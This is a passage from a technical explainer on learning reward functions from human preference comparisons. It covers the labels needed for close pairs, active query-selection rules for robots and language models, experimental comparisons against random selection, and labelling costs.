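Human errors lower the one-bit limit. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, so finding one reward function among 1,024 takes about 19 answers instead of ten, even with ideal pairs. Errors at these rates made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

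Close pairs are much worse. With a reward gap of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the better option only about 55% of the time. Suppose a developer asks n people and goes with the majority. For a small gap g, each person chooses the better option with probability of about ½ + g/4, so on average it leads by ng/2 votes. Chance moves the lead up or down by about √n votes. For the better option to win 95% of the time, the average lead has to be 1.645 times as large as this random variation:

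$$\frac{ng}{2} \;\geq\; 1.645\sqrt{n} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n \;\geq\; \frac{10.8}{g^2}$$

For a gap of 0.2, this gives about 270 answers. Halving the gap quadruples that number, because the lead grows in proportion to n while the random variation grows only with the square root of n. The costs below assume seven minutes per answer and $16 an hour, as for the long chatbot answers discussed earlier.

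| Reward gap | People choosing the better option | Answers for 95% reliability | Cost of settling one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1 | $2 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | $20 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 43 | $80 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 270 | $500 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | $2,000 |

A cleverer way of counting the answers can't get round the square. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower limit for any method that uses n independent answers and makes the wrong choice with probability of at most α:

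$$n \;\geq\; \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{g\,\tanh(g/2)} \;\approx\; \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{g^2}$$

The proof measures how different the answers would look if the other option were the better one. For a small gap, this difference is about g²/2 per answer, so halving the gap leaves each answer with a quarter of the evidence. With a gap of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 82 answers. No method achieves 82 with a fixed number of answers, since majority vote is already the best rule in that case, and it needs about 270. Counting the votes as they come in and stopping when one option leads by 15 takes about 136 answers on average. (People may also split almost evenly because they fail to notice a large difference, and then the formula applies to the small gap that their choices show.)

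The same law applies to larger rankings. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) reports that finding the best k of n items from randomly chosen pairs takes on the order of n log n/Δ² comparisons, where Δ is how far the kth-best item is ahead of the next one. No method that picks pairs at random can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

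All these figures assume the answers are independent. Asking one person 270 times won't work because, as Jamieson and Nowak point out, they may give the same wrong answer every time. Asking 270 different people avoids this, but they may want different things, and the majority answer then shows what most of them prefer.

### Between obvious and close

Choosing the wrong option in a close pair often matters little, but not always. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward measures how reliably people choose between the options, not how much is at stake. A subtle error in medical advice could easily produce a 55–45 split, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 points.

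Developers also don't have to settle every pair separately, because a reward model combines evidence from many pairs. Suppose they need to know whether saving one minute on the coffee robot's trip is worth 1.3 extra spoonfuls of spilled coffee. With the weights above, the gap is 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, and settling the question directly takes about 270 answers. Asking about ten minutes and 13 spoonfuls tests the same trade-off between the weights, but the gap is now 2, so people choose the better option 88% of the time and three answers are enough. This works only if the tenth minute matters as much to people as the first, and only if the robot can produce trips that differ this much.

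Shen and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula. With a single feature, the information that one answer gives about its weight is

$$x^2\,p(1-p)$$

where x is the difference in the feature between the two behaviours and p is the probability that people choose the better one. Making the behaviours more different increases x², but it also pushes p towards 1, where p(1 − p) vanishes. The product is largest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where people choose the better option 92% of the time. A gap of 0.2 gives a 44th as much information, and a gap of 10 about a 97th.

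To choose pairs with a moderate gap in reward, the learner must already have a fair idea of the rewards, which is what it needs the labels for. Early in training, the policy's behaviour varies so much that many pairs are obvious, and obvious pairs soon stop teaching the learner much about the ranking. Later, a skilled policy tends to produce two good answers that differ only slightly, and deciding which is better may take hundreds of people.

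## How can a learner choose better pairs to ask about?

The learner doesn't know the true reward function, but it can keep several that all fit the answers so far. If they predict different choices for some pair, a person's answer to that pair will count against some of them. Researchers call the search for such pairs active query selection, and it usually goes like this:

1. The learner collects many candidate pairs, often from behaviour the policy has already produced.
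2. A selection rule gives each candidate a score.
3. A person compares the highest-scoring pair, or the highest-scoring few.
4. The learner updates its reward estimates and scores the candidates again.

Most of the research concerns the scoring rule in step 2.

### Ensemble disagreement

Christiano and colleagues used a simple rule in their 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. For every pair they planned to show, they drew ten candidate pairs and had each model predict which clip a person would choose. They then showed the pairs whose predictions varied most:

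$$\text{score} \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k-\bar p\big)^2$$

K is the number of models, p_k is model k's predicted probability that the person chooses A, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. If the three models predict 95%, 50% and 5%, the score is 0.135. If all three predict the same probability, the score is zero, whether that probability is 95%, where the choice is obvious, or 50%.

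The rule takes little compute, but three models trained on nearly the same labels can make the same mistake about a pair. Their predictions then agree, so the pair scores zero and the learner doesn't ask about it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a system for building comparison data for language models, used 20 small networks on top of one shared language model. During training, a penalty keeps each network near its own random starting weights, which stops all 20 from settling on the same solution.

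A second penalty keeps each network's rewards centred near zero. Without it, one network could score every answer five points higher than another network does and still predict the same choices. That difference would look like uncertainty about the answers.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2017, for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features. The learner assigns a probability to each possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each of these by the probability of that answer if those weights were correct. This reduces their total below 1, and the learner asks about the pair it expects to reduce the total most.

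If the person chooses A, the total falls from 1 to P̄(A), the average predicted probability of A. The amount removed is therefore 1 − P̄(A), and this happens with probability P̄(A). Adding the same calculation for B gives

$$\text{score} \;=\; 1-\bar P(A)^2-\bar P(B)^2$$

The highest possible score is 0.5, when the average prediction is 50–50. Choosing the pair with the highest score would be a good rule if people never made mistakes, because that pair would split the learner's belief in half.

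People do make mistakes, however, and Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in *Asking Easy Questions* that the rule then has a serious flaw. If the two clips are identical, every set of weights predicts a 50% chance of A, so either answer halves every share. The pair therefore scores 0.5, which Bıyık and colleagues proved is the highest possible score, but the learner has found out nothing, because all the shares shrank by the same factor.

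The rule had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect search. The software usually stops at a pair that scores better than similar pairs, and that pair may be much more informative than the highest-scoring pair overall. A more powerful search could therefore make the learner's questions worse.

### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* recommends information gain instead. As described earlier, this is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. To calculate it, the learner draws M reward functions at random from its current belief, so that plausible ones come up more often. It works out the probability p_i that a person with each reward function would choose A, and then computes

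$$\text{score} \;=\; H(\bar p)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a two-way choice in bits. Two identical clips now get the lowest possible score. The average prediction is 50%, which gives 1 bit, but every p_i is also 50%, which takes the bit away again.

The three rules can rank the same pairs quite differently. In this example the learner has only three reward functions.

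| Predicted chance of choosing A | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 bits |
| 75%, 50%, 25% | 0.042 | 0.50 | 0.13 bits |
| 99%, 99%, 60% | 0.034 | 0.24 | 0.21 bits |
| 95%, 50%, 5% | 0.135 | 0.50 | 0.48 bits |

The third pair ranks above the fourth by disagreement but below it by information gain. For the third pair, every reward function predicts that people will often choose the option it scores lower, so one answer is weak evidence for any of them. For the fourth, an answer of B would almost rule out two of the three reward functions.

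The learner picks each question without planning the later ones, which could in principle produce a poor sequence. Bıyık and colleagues proved a limit on how many extra questions this can require, for a fixed list of possible questions and ignoring sampling errors. To collect a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best possible sequence, the learner needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as that sequence contains. For 95% of the information, that is at most about three times as many.

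They also worked out when the learner should stop asking. The learner subtracts the cost of each question from its information gain and stops when every remaining question has a negative value. If an answer costs $2 and a bit of information is worth $40 to the developer, the learner should stop once no pair offers more than 0.05 bits. The cost can differ between questions, for example because some take longer to answer.

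Information gain depends on the reward functions the learner can consider. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had people teach a robot a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward that is a weighted sum of speed and angle can only favour hitting harder or softer and further left or right, so the best shot always lies at a corner of the robot's range. A learner restricted to such rewards could not learn from any answer that someone liked a target in the middle, and it kept asking about shots near the edges, even ones that missed the whole target area.

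The researchers replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that estimates the reward for every possible shot and how uncertain each estimate is. They also derived a formula that approximates the information gain without drawing thousands of random reward functions. Gaussian processes become slow when the behaviour has many features, so the method suits a golf shot much better than a chatbot's answer.

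### Maximum regret

A learner can also find out a lot about the reward without changing its own behavior. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show this with a simulated car in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. They drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights and found the best drive for each. The weights were spread evenly, but the quality of the resulting drives clustered around a few values, because many different weights led to practically the same drive.

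Suppose the coffee robot has two sensible routes. On the fast route it takes two minutes and spills three spoonfuls, and on the careful route it takes five minutes and spills nothing. The owner's weights are unknown, so the table shows the penalty for each trip under three possible sets of weights.

| Cost of a minute and a spoonful | Fast trip | Careful trip | Best trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 9 | 15 | Fast |
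| 1 and 3 | 11 | 5 | Careful |
| 10 and 1 | 23 | 50 | Fast |

It matters a good deal whether the first or second row is right. If the robot takes the fast trip when the second row is right, the cost is 11/5, or 2.2 times the lowest possible. If it takes the careful trip when the first row is right, the cost is 15/9, or 1.67 times the lowest possible. Wilde and colleagues call these ratios regret. Their rule adds the two ratios and multiplies the sum by how probable each set of weights is:

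$$\text{score} \;=\; \Pr(w_P)\,\Pr(w_Q)\left[\frac{c(P,w_Q)}{c(Q,w_Q)}+\frac{c(Q,w_P)}{c(P,w_P)}\right]$$

P is the best behaviour under weights w_P, Q is the best under w_Q, and c is the cost. Here the bracket equals 3.87. For the first and third rows it equals 2, the lowest possible value, because the robot takes the fast trip under both sets of weights.

The robot could still find out whether the penalty per minute is 3 or 10 by showing the owner one trip that takes six minutes and spills seven spoonfuls, and another that takes seven minutes and spills two. This pair could score well on information gain, even though the robot would never take either trip. The regret rule only considers behaviours that are best under some set of weights. It also tends to produce pairs in which people can easily tell the two behaviours apart, since their total penalties differ a lot.

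In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, the quality of the learned behaviour predicted performance in new situations better than the accuracy of the weights did. Ignoring the exact weights could still cause problems if the robot moves to an office where the third row calls for a different route.

Finding the highest-scoring pair exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so the method samples many sets of reward weights in advance and plans the best route for each. This is practical for a small driving problem, but for a language model it could mean a separate training run for every sampled reward. Simulated users gave all the answers in the tests.

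### Choosing a whole batch

All these rules score one pair at a time, but a developer with a hundred people on call can't wait for each answer before choosing the next pair. If the developer instead takes the ten highest-scoring pairs at once, they may all amount to practically the same question, like the 50 questions about minutes and spoonfuls in the earlier example.

Ideally, the learner would choose the ten pairs whose answers together give the most information. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) calculate in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pairs from a shortlist of 200. A computer that checked a million of them a second would need about 700 years. Each check is also slow, because it must account for the 1,024 possible combinations of answers to ten questions.

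They tried several substitutes. One sorts the shortlist into ten clusters of similar questions and takes the most central question from each. Another repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and throws out the less informative one until ten are left. Their preferred method uses a determinantal point process, which favours sets that are both informative and varied. For two questions with information gains q₁ and q₂, the value of the set is

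$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,\big(1-S^2\big)$$

where S measures how similar the questions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Two questions worth 0.7 bits each with a similarity of 0.99 get 0.005. Replacing one of them with a question worth only 0.5 bits, but with a similarity of 0.2 to the first, raises the value to 0.118. The learner builds the batch by repeatedly adding whichever question raises the value most. This doesn't guarantee the best set, but it finishes quickly. It worked best in four of the five simulated tasks, and throwing out near-duplicates worked best in the other.

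Batches also reduce the time people spend waiting. The software took between 36 and 146 seconds per question, depending on the task, when it designed each one separately, and about three seconds per question in batches of ten. Part of the difference came from choosing among ready-made clips instead of designing new ones. But with a batch of ten, the software can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth question. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches, while each answer still teaches the learner a lot, and making them larger later.

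### Asking only about unsettled pairs

Developers of language models often begin with a fixed collection of prompts, each with two answers, and want a reward model that picks the better answer in every pair. Many methods for this ask about the pair with the most uncertain reward gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a very uncertain gap may still have an obvious sign. Their rule is

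$$\text{score} \;=\; D-|\hat g|$$

where ĝ is the estimated reward gap and D is the uncertainty width, meaning that the true gap very probably lies within D of the estimate.

Suppose one pair has a width of 2.0 and an estimated gap of 3.0. The true gap is probably between 1.0 and 5.0, so the first answer is better even at the bottom of the range. The score is −1.0. A second pair has a width of 0.8 and an estimated gap of 0.1. Its true gap could be between −0.7 and 0.9, so either answer might be better, and the score is 0.7. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second pair. A rule based only on width selects the first pair, although the learner can already tell which of its answers people prefer.

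Another common rule is to ask about the pair with the smallest estimated gap. Suppose a third pair has a gap of 0.02 and a width of 0.05. A learner following this rule would ask about that pair first, even though its estimates already show that the answers are nearly tied. Under the previous rule, the pair scores only 0.03.

The saving can be large when a few pairs are close and the rest are easy. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d pairs, in which an answer about one pair says nothing about the others. All the true gaps are 1 except for one small gap, ε. Settling a pair takes a number of answers proportional to 1 divided by the square of its gap, as in the earlier discussion of close pairs. The width-only rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs. The new rule stops asking about a pair once its range no longer includes zero. Leaving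 out constants and logarithms, the totals are

$$\text{width only: } \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{width minus gap: } d+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the two figures are 10,000 and 200. Real pairs share features, so an answer about one usually helps with others, and few datasets have just one close pair.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate method, with a general guarantee on the number of labels. The proof requires that earlier answers not affect which questions come later, and a learner that chooses its own questions breaks this condition. The method therefore ends by asking people all the selected questions again and training only on the new answers. The simple rule skips this step and doesn't have the general guarantee.

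### Looking for large gaps instead

Melikidze and colleagues do almost the opposite, looking for pairs in which one answer is probably much better. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a prompt at 4.0, 3.6 and 1.0, each plus or minus 0.5. If the uncertainty width of each pair is 1.0, Zhao and Jun's rule gives 0.6 to the pair of first and second answers and −2.0 to the pair of first and third, so it would compare the two high-scoring answers.

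One of Melikidze and colleagues' rules, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one answer's score range to the bottom of the other's. For the first and third answers, this is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.0. For the first and second, it is only 4.5 − 3.1 = 1.4, so DeltaUCB compares the first and third. Their other rule, DRTS, draws a random score for each answer from its range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. The random draws add some variety to the pairs.

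In direct preference optimisation, comparing a good answer with a bad one can be useful, even though the earlier rules would rate the pair as nearly useless because its label is so easy to predict. The policy trains on the pair itself and may not yet have learned to avoid the bad answer, so a large gap in quality gives it a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. It learns little from a pair of excellent answers, and possibly the wrong thing.

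Melikidze and colleagues separated the two uses by training both a reward model and a policy on the data from each rule. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a model gives better answers higher scores. The policy score is the average result on tests of mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100.

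| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| One large and one small model (DeltaQwen) | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |

InfoMax was about as good as random choice for training the reward model and clearly worse for training the policy. It tended to pick answers from small, erratic models, so even the winning answer was often mediocre. DTS found excellent answers, but the winners averaged 4.86 out of 5 and the losers 4.58, so there was little to learn from the difference. DRTS produced a much wider gap, with averages of 4.75 for winners and 1.97 for losers.

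DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a model with 32 billion weights with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Of the methods compared, it produced the best policy but the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the answers, since a reward model also has to judge answers from other sources. DeltaQwen's advantage disappeared with two other methods of training the policy.

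DeltaUCB's success on both tests shows that the two aims don't always conflict. In the calculation by Shen and colleagues described earlier, the learner learned most about the weight of a single feature from pairs with a reward gap of about 2.4, so a fairly large gap can help the reward model too. Zhao and Jun wanted to order every pair correctly, which makes close pairs important, and they leave open how much correct ordering helps the policy.

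An AI judge provided all the labels in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, and most of the differences in the policy averages came from a single test, which measured general helpfulness. The results are good evidence that the best pairs depend on what the developer will train, but weaker evidence about which rule would work best with human labels.

### The computing bill

Doubling the number of behaviours roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, so 200 behaviours give 19,900 pairs and 400 give 79,800. To calculate information gain, the learner calculates the probability of each of the two possible answers for every pair, under every sampled reward function. With 200 behaviours and 1,000 reward functions, that is 39.8 million probabilities.

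This takes less computation than it seems to, because the learner needs to calculate each behaviour's reward only once per reward function. That makes 200,000 rewards, and the rest is subtraction and a simple formula. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds if the reward is a weighted sum. With a language model, most of the computation goes into reading each answer. The 20 networks in *ActiveUltraFeedback* share one reading, so the ensemble needs little more computation than a single reward model.

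Producing the candidates can take far more computing than scoring them. A robot or game-playing policy generates plenty of clips during training anyway, but a language model has to write extra answers, most of which the learner rejects. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models answer every prompt, then chose two of the answers. Generating 1.8 million answers to about 61,000 prompts took roughly 600 hours on one graphics processor. Choosing the pairs and updating the reward model took another 32 hours.

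Writing only two answers per prompt would have taken about 40 hours, assuming the same time per answer. The selection therefore added about 590 hours, or around $1,800 at $3 an hour. That comes to three cents per pair, whereas a human comparison takes seven minutes and costs about $2.

The costs are different with an AI judge. The judge took 600 hours to grade all 30 answers to every prompt because the researchers wanted to compare many selection rules. Grading only the two selected answers would take about 40 hours, or a fifth of a cent per pair. Selecting a pair would then cost about 15 times as much as labeling it, so selection would be worthwhile mainly if it produced better training data.

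A smaller pool of models may reduce the computation needed. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the five largest and five smallest models, DRTS remained competitive with using all 30. Using only the 15 largest made the policy substantially worse because their answers were too similar in quality. The researchers suggest that a future system could choose which models to use before generating any answers.

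## Does choosing the pairs save human labels in practice?

A selection rule saves labels only if it gets better results than random selection with the same number of labels. Random selection is harder to beat than it sounds, because it takes almost no computing and a badly trained reward model can't skew which pairs are picked.

### Robots and games

Christiano and colleagues ran this test on their own method in 2017. They trained policies on the same robot tasks and Atari games, choosing the pairs by ensemble disagreement in one version and at random in the other. A program labeled every pair using the true score, so the labels contained no human error.

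On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement made the policy worse. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and suggested estimating how useful each answer would be instead. The test was small, with five runs per robot task and three per game, but the success of the 2017 experiments is still no evidence that the selection rule helped.

Other rules for choosing pairs may work better. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared several rules on 12 simulated tasks, including making a robot run, twirling a pen with a robot hand and finding a way through a maze. The learner started with 8 labels and could ask for 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program gave the answers and got 5% to 15% of them wrong. The researchers measured how well each reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other pairs.

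They tried five ways of estimating the learner's uncertainty. When the learner chose pairs by information gain, most of the five did better than with random pairs. An ordinary ensemble of five networks clearly improved, but dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, showed no improvement. When the learner chose pairs by disagreement, as in 2017, the two most accurate methods did no better than with random pairs.

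However, more accurate reward models didn't lead to noticeably better policies. Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the rewards that the five methods learned with information gain, and these policies all performed about equally well.

### A large saving with a mixed pool

Melikidze and colleagues report a much bigger effect for language models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB, the two rules for finding pairs with a large gap in quality, scored higher than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. That is 83% to 92% fewer pairs. Reward models improved more slowly, needing about 40,000 selected pairs, or about a third fewer, to match one trained on the full dataset without selection.

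The table shows the gains over the starting model from using all the pairs, in points out of 100. The policy columns are averages over four tests for three methods that train directly on comparisons. These are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two of its variants, IPO and SimPO.

| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Policy, DPO | Policy, IPO | Policy, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
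| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| Large gap, with random draws (DRTS) | 31.2 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

With DPO, the two older rules did worse than random choice, while DRTS beat it by about 8 points. With SimPO, DRTS led by only 1.5 points, about as much as SimPO scores vary between repeated runs. Random pairs needed a large dataset to do this well, so DRTS could still save labels even where its final advantage was small. But a developer with 60,000 random pairs would gain 12 points by switching from DPO to SimPO, without paying for more labels, which is more than DRTS gained over random choice with DPO.

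The 8-point lead also depends heavily on the test of general helpfulness. Without that test, DRTS led random choice by 4.7 points and DeltaUCB led it by 3.1. On three other collections of prompts, with all four tests included, the two rules led by about 5 to 7 points. The advantage under DPO looks real, but its size varies with the tests and prompts used.

The evidence that choosing pairs improves reward models is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection five times, the reward models gained an average of 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 27.8 for random pairs in the table. The repeats may have used settings tuned for policies, which would lower these figures. The repeats gave stronger support for better policies, with average gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

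### No consistent saving with a model's own answers

Lee and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied online training, in which the policy keeps writing new answers and learns from labels on them. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. They gave random and active selection the same number of labels and ran each setting three times.

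Their active rule has two steps. It first picks the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write. Among the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest reward gap according to the policy itself. (In DPO, the change in an answer's probability since the start of training serves as its reward.)

The main measure was the win rate, meaning how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. The judge was the same model that had labelled the training pairs. The researchers also measured general ability as the average score on seven standard tests. The table shows six of the settings, with the change in ability in percentage points.

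| Model, goal and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 86% | 79% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 1.7B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 98% | 97% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
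| Llama 3B, instructions, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random pairs gave higher win rates than actively selected pairs with the GPT-5 judges. For the 7-billion-weight model, active selection produced a policy that did no better with the judge than the starting policy. Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

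In the Qwen row, where the judge was DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, the win rate reached 98% while general ability fell by more than 5 points. In another run, Gemma learned from a reward model built to judge safety. Its answers to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters before training and 59 after 200 steps. After 500 steps all 16 were blank, but its win rate was above 70%, which on its own would have suggested that training was going well.

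Oh and colleagues found that active selection helped most clearly by preventing collapses like this. Gemma sometimes lost much of its ability during harmlessness training with random pairs, but not with active selection. Llama also collapsed in some harmlessness runs with random pairs, but in the last row of the table, active selection led to the collapse. When a stronger reward model judged instruction following, Gemma and the small Qwen model lost 9 to 10 points on average under both methods. Each setting had only three runs, so a single collapse can determine the average, and it's hard to tell how much protection active selection gives.

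### Tests with human labels

In all these tests, a program or another model gave the labels. Researchers can use human judgements without collecting new ones by replaying an existing dataset. The learner is given the pairs without the answers, and each time it selects a pair, the software reveals what a person chose. The answers include real mistakes and disagreements. But the learner can select only pairs that someone has already labelled, and a replay can't show whether the selected pairs would take people longer to judge or make them more careless.

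Zhao and Jun tested their rule, which subtracts the estimated gap from the uncertainty width, on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. They compared it with random choice and four other rules. A language model with 2 billion weights turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the learner fitted only a weighted sum of them as the reward model. Each rule picked 50 pairs at a time to be labeled with the recorded choices. They repeated the experiment 50 times, holding back different pairs for testing each time.

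Zhao and Jun's rule consistently predicted the held-back human choices better than the alternatives. D-optimal design, a standard statistical method for estimating all the weights at once, did well early and then stopped improving. Choosing pairs with the smallest estimated gap improved slowly at first but nearly caught up.

Zhao and Jun also tested whether the reward models could pick good answers. Another language model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it rated highest. Two much larger reward models then scored the picks. Zhao and Jun reported improvement as a percentage of the gain from training on random pairs. Suppose randomly chosen answers score 10 on average, picks by a model trained on random pairs score 12, and picks by a model trained with their rule score 12.2. The rule adds 0.2 to a gain of 2, so they would report an improvement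 of 10%. Their rule beat all five alternatives on the scores from both larger models, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Zhou and Biyik got a less encouraging result when they replayed crowdworkers' labels from an earlier project. None of the five methods did better with selected pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor predictions to differences between the crowdworkers, because their own method assumes that all the answers come from one person with one set of preferences. If half the crowd wants a robot to hurry and the other half wants it to be careful, asking more questions about speed won't produce one set of preferences that fits everyone.

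In the 2017 experiments, people answered questions as the learner chose them. But Christiano and colleagues compared selected pairs with random ones only when a program supplied the labels, so their human results don't show whether selection saved people time.

### Why the results conflict

The two language-model experiments had conflicting results even though both included rules that favor pairs with large gaps. One likely reason is that the answers came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the answers of 30 models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion weights. Oh and colleagues chose from a single policy's answers, which probably differed much less in quality.

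The tests with smaller pools, mentioned earlier, show how much this matters:

| Models that wrote the answers | Policy's gain with DRTS |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |

With only the largest models, DRTS gained less than the 4.6 points that random pairs gained from the full pool.

Oh and colleagues explain their result differently. They think the policy's own answers are already so relevant to its training that it learns plenty from random pairs. Both explanations could be true. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion weights, so another rule or a much larger model might behave differently.

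Some rules do worse than random choice because they focus too many questions on one narrow part of the problem. Zhao and Jun built an artificial example with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, in which all the hard pairs tested nearly the same trade-off. The rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap used most of its questions on that trade-off and gave little information about the rest. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than random choice had. Many rules also score pairs with a simplified formula that is accurate only near the learner's current estimate. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical review that nobody has fully studied how accurate these approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

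The experiments also measure success differently. Zhao and Jun count correctly predicted choices, Melikidze and colleagues average test scores, and Oh and colleagues report win rates. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another, as InfoMax did.

Finally, an AI judge may respond to a pair differently from a person. On a standard set of human comparisons, the judge used by Melikidze and colleagues agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their two rules might still work well with people, who should find it easy to compare a very good answer with a very bad one. Rules that look for close pairs are more likely to do worse with people, who may split almost evenly on a close pair, while an AI judge can give a definite answer every time.

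### When selection is likely to pay

Suppose selected pairs give the same result as random pairs with a fraction q of the labels. Selection then saves money if

$$q \;<\; \frac{g+h}{g+h+s}$$

As before, g is the cost of generating a pair and h is the cost of labelling it. Here s is the extra cost of selecting a pair, including the cost of the unused answers.

If computing costs $3 an hour, s is about 3 cents and g is about a fifth of a cent for the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments. The table compares 60,000 random pairs with 10,000 selected ones. It assumes seven minutes per human answer, with ordinary annotators costing $16 an hour and experts $100.

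| Who labels the pairs | Price per label | 60,000 random pairs | 10,000 selected pairs | Saving in labels needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.2 cents | $240 | $330 | 88% |
| Ordinary annotator | $2 | $120,000 | $20,000 | 1.5% |
| Expert | $12 | $720,000 | $120,000 | 0.2% |

When an AI judge labels the pairs, choosing them costs more than labelling more pairs, unless about 7,000 selected pairs are enough. When people label them, almost any saving in labels pays for the computing. Even the slow method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* adds 172 seconds of computing per cycle, which costs about 14 cents. That would be much less than the cost of labelling even if each cycle produced only one $2 human label.

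The larger risk with human labels is that the rule doesn't work. If it requires 10% more labels than random choice, a project that would have paid for 60,000 labels on random pairs pays another $12,000 for labels, plus the cost of computing. A developer could test the rule first by paying about $4,000 for labels on 1,000 selected pairs and 1,000 random ones, then training on each set. Such a test wouldn't detect small differences, but it would probably detect a saving as large as the one Melikidze and colleagues found.

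Choosing which pairs to label is most likely to be worthwhile when labels are expensive and the candidate answers vary widely in quality. It is much less useful when labels cost almost nothing, as in the 2017 Atari experiments.

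## Do numeric ratings capture what comparisons leave out?

Even when people answer without error, a comparison leaves out how much better the winner is. Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot. For 60% of users, version A is 1 unit better than version B. For the other 40%, it is 10 units worse. If everyone picks the version that suits them, A wins 60 to 40, and a Bradley–Terry reward model puts it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But the average effect of switching from B to A is

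$$0.6 \times 1 \;-\; 0.4 \times 10 \;=\; -3.4$$

so A leaves users much worse off on average. Collecting a million more labels wouldn't change this, because they would still split 60–40.

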